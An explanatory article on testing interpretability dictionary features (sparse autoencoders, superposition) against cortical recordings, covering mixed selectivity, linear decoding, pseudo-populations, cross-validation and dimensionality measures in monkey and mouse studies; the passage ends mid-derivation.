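# Testing learned feature directions against cortical recordings with population decoding

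## What are mixed selectivity and dictionary features?

Mixed selectivity means that a single neuron responds to several variables at once, such as the object an animal is looking at and the task it is performing. Dictionary features are directions in an artificial neural network's activity that a learning algorithm finds. Researchers hope that each direction represents a single thing, such as Korean text or the colour pink. Both ideas arose because many individual units, in cortex and in trained networks, are hard to interpret on their own, so neuroscientists and interpretability researchers began studying the activity of whole populations.

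### Population responses and linear decoders

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal one of two objects in one of two contexts. There are four combinations of object and context, called conditions. Each presentation of a condition is a trial, and the neurons respond a little differently on every trial. The firing rates of all N recorded neurons on one trial are the population response, which can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) calls this the activity space. It arranges the trial-averaged rates in a matrix with one column per condition and one row per neuron. Classical work sorted the rows to find neurons with a recognisable function, while population analysis examines the columns and how their points lie relative to one another. The activity of an artificial network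 can be described in the same way, with one axis per unit and one point per input.

A linear decoder multiplies each unit's response by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold:

report "yes" if w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N > θ

The points where the sum equals θ form a plane (a hyperplane when there are more than three axes). The decoder outputs "yes" for points on one side and "no" for points on the other. A split of the conditions into two groups is linearly separable if some plane puts the groups on opposite sides. The decoder is deliberately weak because a biological neuron can do at least this much with its inputs, so a single downstream cell could in principle use any variable that can be read out with a linear decoder.

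### Three kinds of selectivity

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, define the kinds of selectivity with a toy example. Let S be the stimulus (0 or 1) and C the context (0 or 1), and take four neurons with these rates, on a scale from silent to maximal:

| Condition | Pure: C | Pure: S | Linear mixed: 1 − (S + C)/2 | Nonlinear mixed: 1 − S·C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, C = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
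| S = 0, C = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| S = 1, C = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| S = 1, C = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A pure neuron responds to only one variable. A linear mixed neuron responds to both, and their effects add, so switching the stimulus from 0 to 1 lowers its rate by the same 0.5 in either context. In the nonlinear mixed neuron, the variables interact, so switching the stimulus doesn't change the rate in context 0 but silences the cell in context 1. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* mentions the extreme form, the "grandmother" cell, which fires only for one combination of features and not for any of them alone.

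The difference shows up when a decoder has a harder task than naming the stimulus, such as reporting whether stimulus and context match (both 0 or both 1). For every pure or linear mixed neuron, the rates in the two matching conditions add up to the same total as the rates in the two mismatching conditions. In the linear mixed column, for example, 1 + 0 = 0.5 + 0.5. The same is true of any weighted sum of these neurons, so no weights can put both matches on one side of a threshold and both mismatches on the other. For the nonlinear neuron, the totals differ (1 + 0 for matches, 1 + 1 for mismatches). Adding the rates of the two pure neurons to twice the rate of the nonlinear one gives 2 for each match and 3 for each mismatch, so a threshold of 2.5 separates them.

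When two pure neurons are combined with a third that is pure or linear mixed, the four points lie in a plane. If the third neuron is nonlinear mixed instead, the points form a tetrahedron. With only four points, the match problem is the only split that needs the extra dimension. Tye and colleagues point out that as the number of conditions increases, the number of splits that need high dimensionality grows exponentially, and these splits become the majority.

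They also regard pure selectivity as uncommon in cortex, found mostly at the input edges of sensory systems and the output edges of motor systems. But whether a neuron counts as pure or mixed depends on the variables the experimenter picks. Their example is a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It is linear mixed if described by those two variables, but pure if described by "total praise received". Both descriptions are valid, and the firing rates alone do not determine which one to use. Dictionary learning is, in effect, an attempt to derive the variables from the data instead of having the experimenter choose them.

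### Encoding, decoding and held-out data

To classify a real neuron, Tye and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts its rate from the chosen variables and from their products:

rate = b₀ + b_S·S + b_C·C + b_SC·(S·C)

If the product term improves predictions on held-out data, the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. This kind of equation is an encoding model, which predicts each neuron's response from features of the stimulus or task. A decoder does the reverse, predicting a variable from the responses.

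A decoder succeeds if some combination of neurons carries the variable, even if that combination makes up little of the total activity. An encoding model has to explain the responses themselves, so any activity its features leave out worsens its fit. It also gives directions in population activity. The coefficients b_S of the context neuron, the stimulus neuron and the linear mixed neuron in the table form the vector (0, 1, −0.5), which is the direction in which the population's activity moves when the stimulus changes.

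Both kinds of model overfit easily. In a space with 200 axes, a plane can split 150 points in any way, barring special alignments, so a decoder trained on 150 trials from 200 neurons will score 100% on those trials even if their labels were assigned by coin toss. The standard remedy is cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, and scores it on the fifth. This is repeated until each part has served as the test, and the model is judged by the average of the held-out scores.

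The meaning of a good score depends on which data the researcher holds out. If the researcher holds out trials, a good score shows that the model is robust to noise, since the fitting data already include every condition. To show that the model generalizes to new images or sentences, the researcher must hold out stimuli. Holding out whole conditions is a stricter test, because the model must generalize to a combination of variables that was absent from the fitting data.

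### Superposition

Some units in artificial neural networks also respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and interpretability researchers call them polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an image model, another unit responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions in activity space, one for each feature.

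The usual formal model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out in detail, writes the activity vector h as a sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is its direction. This is a linear encoding model for every unit at once, except that nobody knows the features in advance. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) shows an example in which the sum of an image network's responses to an elephant and to a pink ball came close to its response to a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the additivity was significant in the network's responses but absent in the raw pixels.

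Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. With three features in two dimensions, the best arrangement spaces the directions 120° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then reading along the three directions gives 1 for feature 1 and interference of −0.5 for each of the other two. A rectifier (ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero) removes the interference, and recovery is exact. But if all three features are equally active, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time.

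How much of a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent on-off features stored in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear decoder recovers half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A decoder with a rectifier recovers about 95% when each feature is on 5% of the time, and more as the features get rarer. A poor score from a linear decoder is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

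Polysemantic units don't prove superposition either. If two units store two features along perpendicular directions at 45° to the unit axes, both units respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give a different counterexample, a one-unit network that predicts the next word from four mutually exclusive features. The unit achieves a lower loss by firing for two of the features (about 0.7) than for one (about 0.8), so it becomes polysemantic without superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and add that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is none.

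### The sparse autoencoder

Dictionary learning began as a theory of visual cortex. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modelled patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned patterns, penalising both reconstruction error and the use of many patterns at once. The learned patterns were small, oriented edges much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells in primary visual cortex. Interpretability researchers later applied the same method to the activity of artificial neural networks.

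Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct its input using only a few active hidden units. Bricken and colleagues trained one on 8 billion activity vectors from a layer of 512 units. An SAE processes each vector h as follows.

1. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset, multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and rectifies: z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e). There is one output per dictionary entry, and the dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 and studied one of 4,096 most closely.
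2. The result z is the sparse code. Most of its entries are zero, and the remaining ones give the strengths of the active entries.
3. The decoder rebuilds the input as ĥ = b_d + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K. Each dᵢ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix. That column is the feature direction, the vector that entry i adds to the activity when it is active.
4. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over the data, the loss

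L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the code, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Counting the active entries would be a more direct penalty, but a count is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. As Barez and colleagues explain, designers also fix each dᵢ at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the loss by shrinking every zᵢ and stretching every dᵢ to compensate, without making the code any sparser. Even with this constraint, the penalty tends to make active entries smaller than they should be. Several later designs aim largely to correct this or to control the number of active entries directly.

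The terms "encoder" and "decoder" have opposite meanings in SAEs and neuroscience. The SAE's "decoder" maps features to responses, which neuroscientists would call encoding, and its "encoder" recovers feature values from responses, which they would call decoding.

The researcher also chooses the size K, so it does not measure how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues cite the developers of one large public collection of SAEs, who warn that 30 million dictionary entries would not show that there are 30 million features.

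### What a dictionary claims

The loss rewards a compact description of the activity, without reference to stimulus labels or to how the rest of the network uses that activity. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They leave the question open, but lean towards the first view because similar features appear in different models. The same question arises when the method is applied to the brain. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a sparse autoencoder that splits dopamine neurons' responses into a value part and a salience part, and then asks whether such components are the ground-truth ones.

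Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. Accessibility, near the bottom, means that some decoder can recover a feature's value to a stated accuracy. Identification is stronger and requires the directions to be correct, up to their order, sign and scale. Claims about what the network does with a feature rank higher still and require interventions. Anyone who presents a dictionary as the units of a code is claiming at least identification, which accessibility does not establish.

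If a dictionary's code z is multiplied by an invertible matrix, each new entry is a linear blend of the old ones. A linear model with freely fitted weights can undo the blending, so it predicts held-out responses exactly as well from the new code as from the original. Its score is therefore evidence for the space that the dictionary spans, but not for the individual directions. Testing the directions requires a task on which the dictionary could succeed while blended or random sets of directions fail. If those sets do just as well, that casts doubt on the claim that the dictionary has found the units. Designing such a test means deciding what to hold out, in a model or in cortex, and which rival directions the dictionary has to beat.

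## How is a variable decoded from a population of neurons?

In 2013 Rigotti and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures, to find out which parts of the task a decoder could recover. They had to deal with noisy neurons and with neurons recorded at different times.

On each trial a monkey saw one object, waited, saw a second object, and waited again before one of two memory tests. In the recognition test the monkey saw another sequence of objects and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall test three objects appeared together, and the monkey had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. With four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second, and two tests, there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The recordings came from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The analysis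 tested whether the task type, the first object or the second object could be decoded from the firing rates in each short time bin.

### Building a population from separate recordings

A decoder for 237 neurons needs 237 firing rates from one trial, but the neurons were never all recorded in the same trial. Rigotti and colleagues therefore assembled pseudo-populations. For the condition "recall, object C, then object A", for example, they took neuron 1's firing rate from a randomly chosen trial of that condition. For neuron 2, which may have been recorded weeks later, they used one of its own trials from the same condition. The firing rates of all 237 neurons, collected this way, form a single vector called a pseudo-trial, which the decoder treats like any other population response.

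*Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* pools about 130 neurons from each of two areas, auditory and prefrontal cortex. It draws 50 pseudo-trials for each condition and neuron, with repetition, and repeats the process 500 times. The stated reason for pooling is to make the decoder as accurate as possible. Accuracy matters most when the finding is a failure to decode, since a weak decoder would fail even if the neurons encoded the variable.

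A small dataset can yield many pseudo-trials. With 237 neurons and ten trials per neuron in each condition, there are 10²³⁷ ways to combine the trials, but each neuron still contributes only ten measurements per condition. Trials also have to be split into training and test sets before they are mixed. Otherwise, the same recorded trial can appear in both sets, and the decoder is tested partly on data it was trained on.

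Rigotti and colleagues split the trials into training and test sets 1,000 times and averaged the test scores. The peak scores for all three variables were close to 100%.

### What the splits and the sampling guard against

Holding out trials protects against overfitting, and repeating the split keeps the result from depending on one lucky division of the data. But the 1,000 splits reuse the same trials from the same two monkeys, so the narrow spread of their scores doesn't indicate how well decoding would work in a third monkey. Because only trials are held out, the scores show only robustness to noise.

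Unequal trial counts can also inflate decoding accuracy. If 80% of the trials are recall trials, a decoder that always outputs "recall" scores 80%. A less obvious problem arises when two variables are correlated. If a trained animal nearly always turns left for stimulus A and right for stimulus B, a decoder could predict the action from a brain area that responds only to the stimulus. Decodanda, a Python package for decoding neural activity, addresses both problems by drawing the same number of data points from every condition, so the training data for each stimulus contain equal numbers of left and right turns. This works only for variables that the experimenter measured, which may not include the animal's posture or alertness.

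Firing rates drift over a session, and calcium imaging blurs activity across neighbouring moments because it tracks neurons through a slow fluorescent signal. If a researcher cuts each trial into ten time bins and randomly assigns the bins to training or test, most test bins will have a near-copy in the training set. Decodanda keeps all bins from a trial in the same set, and the user can also set a minimum time gap between trials. The software also shuffles the labels relative to the neural data and repeats the whole analysis to estimate the score expected by chance.

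Drift in firing rates is a particular worry for task type in the monkey data. The two objects varied from trial to trial, but recognition and recall came in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. A neuron whose rate rose slowly through the session could therefore fire differently in the two tasks without coding the task. Randomly splitting trials into training and test sets doesn't solve this, because each block supplies trials to both sets. Holding out whole blocks would be a stricter test.

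### Decoding without average selectivity

A neuron is usually considered selective for task type if its average firing rate differs between recognition and recall trials. Rigotti and colleagues removed this selectivity from every neuron by adding noise that made the two averages equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions. They could still decode the task type from the population.

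A small example shows how that is possible. Take two tasks and two objects, A and B. Neuron 1 fires at rate 1 for A in recognition and for B in recall, and is otherwise silent. Neuron 2 fires at rate 1 for A in either task. Each neuron has an average rate of 0.5 in both tasks, so neither is selective for task by the usual criterion. Now add the two rates and report "recognition" if the sum exceeds 1.5:

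| Condition | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, A | 1 | 1 | 2 | recognition (right) |
| Recognition, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | recall (wrong) |
| Recall, A | 0 | 1 | 1 | recall (right) |
| Recall, B | 1 | 0 | 1 | recall (right) |

The decoder classifies three of the four conditions correctly, where guessing would get two. Noise aside, a single weighted sum can't classify all four conditions correctly, because its average would then be higher in recognition than in recall, which is impossible when every neuron has the same average in both. With more conditions, one error lowers accuracy less, so the maximum accuracy is 7/8 with eight conditions and 23/24 with 24. A decoder that combines several weighted sums can avoid even that error.

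The time course in the monkeys fits this account. Before the first object appeared, there were only two conditions, one per task, so equalizing the averages removed everything that distinguished them, and accuracy was at chance. As the monkeys saw more objects, accuracy rose towards its level in the unaltered data. The same control gave similar results for the two objects, and so did a stricter version that subtracted the whole linear part of each neuron's mixed selectivity and left only the interactions between variables.

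The control also makes drift less of a concern. Drift that shifts a neuron's rate by the same amount in every condition of a block changes only the task average, which the control removes. Such drift can't easily explain why accuracy rose later in the trial.

### Making extra neurons

Accuracy after the control was higher with more neurons, so Rigotti and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of a population of 1,000. They created the additional neurons by relabeling the objects in the recorded neurons' responses. For example, one recorded cell responded to object C as the first object, most strongly in the recognition task. Reassigning its responses to A, B, C and D to trials with B, D, A and C, respectively, creates a cell that prefers A in the same setting. Four objects have 24 possible orderings, so 237 neurons can yield at most 5,688 versions, including the originals.

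This extrapolation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the objects are interchangeable, so that for every cell preferring C there could just as well be one preferring A. If the cortex devoted more cells to one object, perhaps because it was more striking, relabelling would remove that imbalance. The second is that the 237 recorded cells are typical of their neighbours. Relabelling can change which object a cell prefers, but it can't add kinds of response that the electrodes didn't record.

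### What pseudo-populations lose

Neurons recorded together share some of their noise. For example, many cells may respond weakly on the same trial if the animal's attention lapses. Combining responses from different trials destroys these noise correlations, a limitation that *Task-dependent recurrent dynamics in visual cortex* notes for its pseudo-populations of 125 neurons from monkey temporal cortex.

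The loss can matter a great deal in principle. Suppose n neurons all fire d spikes per second more for one stimulus than for another. Each has noise variance σ², and the noise of every pair has correlation ρ. The best linear decoder simply adds up the rates, and its squared ratio of signal to noise is

n·d² / (σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

In a pseudo-population ρ is zero, so the ratio grows in proportion to n. With ρ = 0.1, 237 neurons give the same ratio as about 9.6 independent ones, and adding more neurons could never raise it above that of ten. But a pseudo-population can also underestimate the real accuracy. If two neurons prefer opposite stimuli, the decoder subtracts one rate from the other, which partly cancels the shared noise.

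Researchers with simultaneous recordings can measure how coordination between neurons affects decoding. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, which trains linear decoders on activity from mouse cortex, shuffles the order of trials separately for each neuron, within each trial type, and decodes again. Shuffling preserves each neuron's responses and removes only the coordination between neurons.

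Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, made this comparison in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a location on a screen. Their probes recorded an average of 177 single neurons at once. In each of 13 sessions, they compared the real population with 100 shuffled versions. Decoding from the real population was significantly worse in seven sessions, better in one, and not significantly different in five. Even where the difference was highly significant, as in their example sessions, the two accuracies were very similar. A similar deficit appeared while the cue was on the screen and when the monkey moved its eyes to respond, so it wasn't specific to memory. Pseudo-populations therefore probably overestimate decoding accuracy in the prefrontal cortex slightly, at least in tasks like this one. Rigotti and colleagues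 likewise found that the correlations they had neglected had no appreciable effect on their decoding accuracy.

### Object identity in mouse visual cortex

In a 2026 *eLife* study of object coding across mouse visual areas, microscopes imaged hundreds or thousands of neurons at once, so there was no need to splice trials. The mice watched movies of up to four computer-rendered objects whose position, size, orientation and lighting changed continuously. The recordings covered 489,182 neurons across 31 mice. Of these, 222,239 were in the primary visual cortex (V1) and most of the rest were in nine other visual areas.

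For each area, a linear decoder (logistic regression) was trained to identify the object from a fraction of a second of activity and tested with ten-fold cross-validation. Accuracy rises with the number of neurons, and the recordings included about 19 times as many neurons from V1 as from one of the smaller areas, so the main comparison used 64 neurons from each area.

Some mice had seen two objects and others four, which makes percentages hard to compare. The researchers converted the scores into bits of information:

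I = Σ pᵢⱼ log₂[pᵢⱼ / (pᵢ qⱼ)]

Here pᵢⱼ is the fraction of tests in which object i was on screen and the decoder's output was j, while pᵢ and qⱼ are the overall frequencies of that object and that output. The sum runs over all pairs. A perfect decoder scores 1 bit for two equally frequent objects and 2 bits for four. Intermediate accuracy scores much lower, with 75% correct on two objects giving only 0.19 bits when errors are equally common both ways.

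Three areas on the outer side of the visual cortex (LM, LI and AL) carried more linearly decodable information about the objects than V1, and the other six carried less. Neurons in different areas respond to different parts of the visual field, so the researchers repeated the analysis with neurons that all responded to the same patch, about 20° wide. The three areas still carried more information. This was also true both when the mice were running and when they stood still. Of all the areas, these three also gave the best results when the researchers tested the decoder on ranges of position, size, pose or lighting absent from its training.

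### What a high score means

A high held-out score means that a downstream cell could read out the variable linearly, but it doesn't show that any cell has the weights to do so. Decoding is evidence that a response is sensitive to a feature. In a perspective article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish sensitive responses from functional ones, which make the information available to other processes, such as the preparation of a movement.

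In the mouse recordings, object identity could be decoded even though no choice or reward depended on it. With all the recorded neurons included, decoders for several areas, including V1, matched or beat the accuracy of mice trained to tell the objects apart. Of the 31 imaged mice, 28 had no such training, and all 31 were only watching the objects.

Showing that the brain uses a variable requires interfering with the neural activity that carries it. Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions*, trained mice to run through a virtual maze and turn towards the wall colour that matched an earlier cue. When they used light to silence patches of cortex, performance suffered most after silencing visual areas, the posterior parietal cortex or the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation.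 They then looked for neurons that combined the current cue with the remembered one, as the task requires. These neurons were densest in the retrosplenial cortex and sparsest in the parietal cortex, even though the mice needed both areas. The density of these neurons was therefore a poor guide to which areas mattered for the task. Silencing also has limits, and Kira and colleagues note that it may have disrupted other functions, such as vision itself.

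Rigotti and colleagues also compared correct and error trials in the recall task, where the monkeys made enough mistakes to allow it. They trained a decoder on correct trials, then tested it on held-out correct trials and on error trials. It identified the two objects equally well in both, and a further check showed that this was not because the scores had reached their maximum. The monkeys' prefrontal neurons therefore carried the right objects in a linearly readable form even when the monkeys answered wrongly. However, the population activity spanned fewer dimensions on error trials.

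## How many dimensions does cortical activity have?

The dimensionality of a set of population responses is the smallest number of axes needed to specify the position of every point in the set. Points on a line have dimensionality one and points on a flat sheet have dimensionality two, even if the recording includes thousands of neurons. Noise makes this definition hard to apply, because each neuron varies in its own way from trial to trial, so a large enough sample of single trials spreads along every axis. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much of the spread comes from the stimulus or the task, and the several measures they use can give very different numbers for the same recording.

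### The four corners of a square

With only the two pure neurons from the earlier table, the four combinations of stimulus and context lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. There are three ways to split the corners into two pairs. A straight line can split them by stimulus or by context, but it cannot make the third split, the match problem, which pairs diagonally opposite corners.

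Adding a third neuron that fires at a rate of 0.1 when stimulus and context are both 1, and is otherwise silent, lifts one corner slightly out of the plane. A decoder can then add the rates of the two pure neurons and subtract 20 times the rate of the third. The result is 0 for both corners on one diagonal (0 + 0 − 0 and 1 + 1 − 2) and 1 for both corners on the other, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two pairs.

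The large weight also multiplies the third neuron's noise by 20. The plane that separates the diagonals passes within 0.025 of every corner, compared with 0.5 for the plane that splits the square by stimulus. A small extra dimension therefore helps a decoder only if the noise is even smaller.

### Three measures of the same shape

Rigotti and colleagues measured dimensionality by counting groupings. With c conditions, there are 2^c ways to assign "yes" or "no" to each condition, including the two in which all conditions get the same answer. If a linear classifier can implement N_c of these assignments, the estimated dimensionality is

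d = log₂(N_c)

The square allows 14 of 16 assignments, which gives d = 3.8, and the lifted corner allows all 16, which gives d = 4. Neither number matches the geometric answers of 2 and 3. The formula is meant for large numbers of inputs, and even at its maximum it gives one more than the number of axes along which the points differ. (Four points that don't share a plane differ along three axes. The fourth dimension in the count is their common offset from zero activity.)

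Shattering dimensionality (SD) uses only the balanced dichotomies, the splits into two equal groups. In its usual form it is the average held-out accuracy of a linear decoder over all m of them:

SD = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_m) / m

Four conditions have three balanced dichotomies, eight have 35, and 16 have 6,435, so researchers with many conditions test a random sample. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a preprint first posted in 2024, Posani, Wang and colleagues define SD differently, as the fraction of dichotomies that a decoder can report with accuracy above a cutoff. The two versions are on different scales. Without noise, the square scores 0.67 as a fraction. As an average, it scores 0.83 if the decoder is at chance on the diagonals, or 0.92 if it gets three of the four corners right. A population with no information scores 0 as a fraction and 0.5 as an average.

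The participation ratio (PR) ignores decoding and describes how the variance is spread. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular axes along which the points vary most. The variances along these axes are the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, and

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, PR is k. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the sum of the others, PR is close to 1, however many others there are.

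| Arrangement of four conditions | Assignments possible | log₂(N_c) | SD (fraction) | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 14 of 16 | 3.8 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Square with one corner lifted by 0.1 | 16 of 16 | 4 | 1 | 2.005 |
| Regular tetrahedron | 16 of 16 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Lifting the corner makes every grouping separable but barely changes the participation ratio (PR). PR therefore barely distinguishes the lifted square from the flat one, while SD doesn't distinguish it from the tetrahedron, whose groupings survive much more noise.

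### Why prefrontal activity reached 24 dimensions

Rigotti and colleagues' memory task had its full 24 conditions only in the delay after the second object. These conditions can be divided into a "yes" group and a "no" group in 2²⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. The researchers used cross-validation on firing rates from an 800-millisecond window in the middle of this delay to estimate how many of these groupings a linear classifier could implement. The number grew as the classifier received more neurons and levelled off near the maximum of 2²⁴, which corresponds to a dimensionality of 24. A simulated population of pure neurons with the same amount of noise had fewer than 8 dimensions. In the earlier delay, after only one object, the recorded population again reached the maximum dimensionality, this time for eight conditions.

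The low figure for pure neurons follows from the way their effects add up. Suppose that every neuron's rate has the form

rate = baseline + task effect + first-object effect + second-object effect

Switching the task shifts the population's activity by a fixed vector, which adds one dimension. The first object has four possible identities, so changing it from A to B, C or D adds three more vectors and three more dimensions. The second object adds another three, for a total of 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, or 8 with the common offset that the log₂ formula includes. Adding neurons or replacing pure neurons with linear mixed ones can't raise this limit, because the linear mixed neurons' rates have the same additive form.

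24 points can differ along as many as 23 axes. The 16 that don't come from the task or either object alone must come from interactions. Three describe how the effect of the first object depends on the task, and three do the same for the second object. Five describe the particular pairing of the two objects, and the last five describe how the effect of that pairing depends on the task. A population that can implement every grouping of the points must have some nonlinear mixed selectivity of all these kinds, or contain cells that represent the same interactions in a more orderly way.

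Rigotti and colleagues showed that the responses were dense, with typical neurons active in many conditions, and that the most selective neurons contributed little to the dimensionality. They could therefore rule out the alternative of a population of "grandmother" cells, with one cell for each of the 24 conditions. For populations larger than the 237 recorded neurons, they used the relabelled copies described earlier, after checking that the copies didn't add artificial dimensions.

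The experiment could not have found more than 24 dimensions. With 50 conditions, the same neurons might have shown 50 dimensions, or only 30. The result rules out an additive code for this task, but it does not show how many dimensions prefrontal cortex can support.

### The collapse on error trials

If monkeys need these interactions to answer correctly, dimensionality should be lower when they make mistakes. Rigotti and colleagues tested this in the recall task, which had 12 conditions, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

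The drop had no obvious technical cause. The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4%, and changes in average firing rate, in the variability of single neurons or in how many neurons were active didn't explain it. The gap between correct and error trials was still significant after the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's selectivity, as in their decoding control, but negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part instead. The loss was therefore in the interactions between variables. The objects were still readable because a decoder can identify them from the linear part alone.

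Rigotti and colleagues suggest that neurons also mix in signals unrelated to the task. If these signals vary more than usual, the interactions change from trial to trial, and a decoder trained to use them fails. Rigotti and colleagues argue mathematically that strongly nonlinear neurons are more sensitive to such disturbances than pure ones. The evidence that the collapse in dimensionality causes the errors is weaker, because nobody manipulated the dimensionality. A lapse of attention could both weaken the interactions and independently lead to a wrong answer.

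### Using repeats to separate signal from noise

Counting groupings works for a few dozen conditions, but an experiment with thousands of images needs another approach. Ordinary PCA is misleading here because noise also has variance. Even if a population carries no information about the images, PCA still returns many axes with positive eigenvalues.

Cross-validated PCA (cvPCA), which Stringer and colleagues applied to mouse visual cortex in 2019, solves this by showing every image at least twice. The researcher finds the principal axes u₁, u₂ and so on from the first set of responses. For each axis, the researcher then projects both sets onto it, subtracts the means, and averages the product over all images s:

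signal variance along u_k = average over s of (u_k · r₁(s)) × (u_k · r₂(s))

Here r₁(s) and r₂(s) are the population's responses to the first and second showings of image s. Suppose that the images contribute a variance of 1 along some axis and noise contributes 3. The variance within one set of responses is then 4, but the covariance between the two sets is 1, because the noise is independent between showings and its products average out to zero. Along an axis that carries only noise, the variance within one set is 3 and the covariance between the sets is about zero. Because the method holds out trials rather than images, it measures only how reliably the population responds to these particular images.

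*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* summarizes results from about 10,000 neurons in primary visual cortex. The responses had about 30 linear dimensions with 32 natural images or 32 gratings, and around 1,000 with 2,800 natural images. Any 32 points can vary along at most 31 dimensions, so the smaller figure mostly reflects the size of the stimulus set. The larger figure is well below its limit of 2,799 and is more informative about the cortex, although it also depends on noise and the number of neurons.

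The signal variance fell from one dimension to the next with no sharp cutoff. It followed a power law, with the variance of the nth dimension proportional to 1/n^α and α close to 1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a similar exponent in macaque primary visual cortex, but with only 166 neurons, too few to be sure of its exact value.

When variance declines this slowly, the number of dimensions depends heavily on the measure used. In an idealized spectrum of exactly 1,000 dimensions with α = 1, the top ten dimensions hold 39% of the variance and the top 100 hold 69%, while the participation ratio is only about 34. Two researchers could therefore correctly report 1,000 and 34 dimensions for the same spectrum.

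The estimated dimensionality also depends on how many neurons are included. *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas and colleagues, 2024) found that half of the neural variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour, but that the total number of reliable dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons. Most of the additional dimensions had no immediate counterpart in behaviour. An estimate from 200 neurons is therefore likely to be too low for the whole area.

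### Forty-three areas of mouse cortex

Posani and colleagues compared cortical areas in mice performing a single task. They used public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience laboratories. The recordings cover 43 cortical regions and, they report, more than 14,000 units. A visual stimulus appeared on one side of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. For blocks of trials, the stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse could learn which side to expect.

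They first asked whether the neurons within an area fall into specialized groups. They fitted an encoding model that predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables, including the stimulus side, the mouse's choice, its whisker movements and the current block. This gave each neuron a profile of eight selectivity values, and a clustering algorithm sorted the profiles into groups. Because such algorithms find groups even in data that has none, the researchers compared the result with artificial data that had the same mean and covariance but no groups.

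Only three of the areas with enough well-fitted neurons had groups significantly clearer than those in the artificial data: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. In the other areas, the profiles formed a continuous spread. Groups reappeared when the researchers pooled neurons from across the cortex, because areas differ from one another even where their own neurons don't form groups. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Anne Churchland, who helped produce the recordings but not the analysis, suggested a developmental reason for the lack of groups: a less structured brain is easier to build because axons don't need precise targets.

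The encoding model explained, on average, only 16% of the variance in held-out trials, so the profiles describe a small part of what these neurons do. A richer set of variables might reveal groups that this set misses.

To measure dimensionality, Posani and colleagues reduced four variables to two values each (stimulus side, stimulus contrast, whisker movement and block), which gave 16 conditions. The participation ratio of the 16 average responses rose from sensory to cognitive areas, and its rank correlation with an area's position in the cortical hierarchy was 0.75. Areas with clearer groups had lower participation ratios.

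A simple case explains the link. If all neurons in an area belong to k groups and the neurons in each group respond identically, the area behaves like k large neurons, and its activity can have at most k dimensions. For less perfect groups placed at random, the preprint derives an upper limit:

PR_max = M · k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

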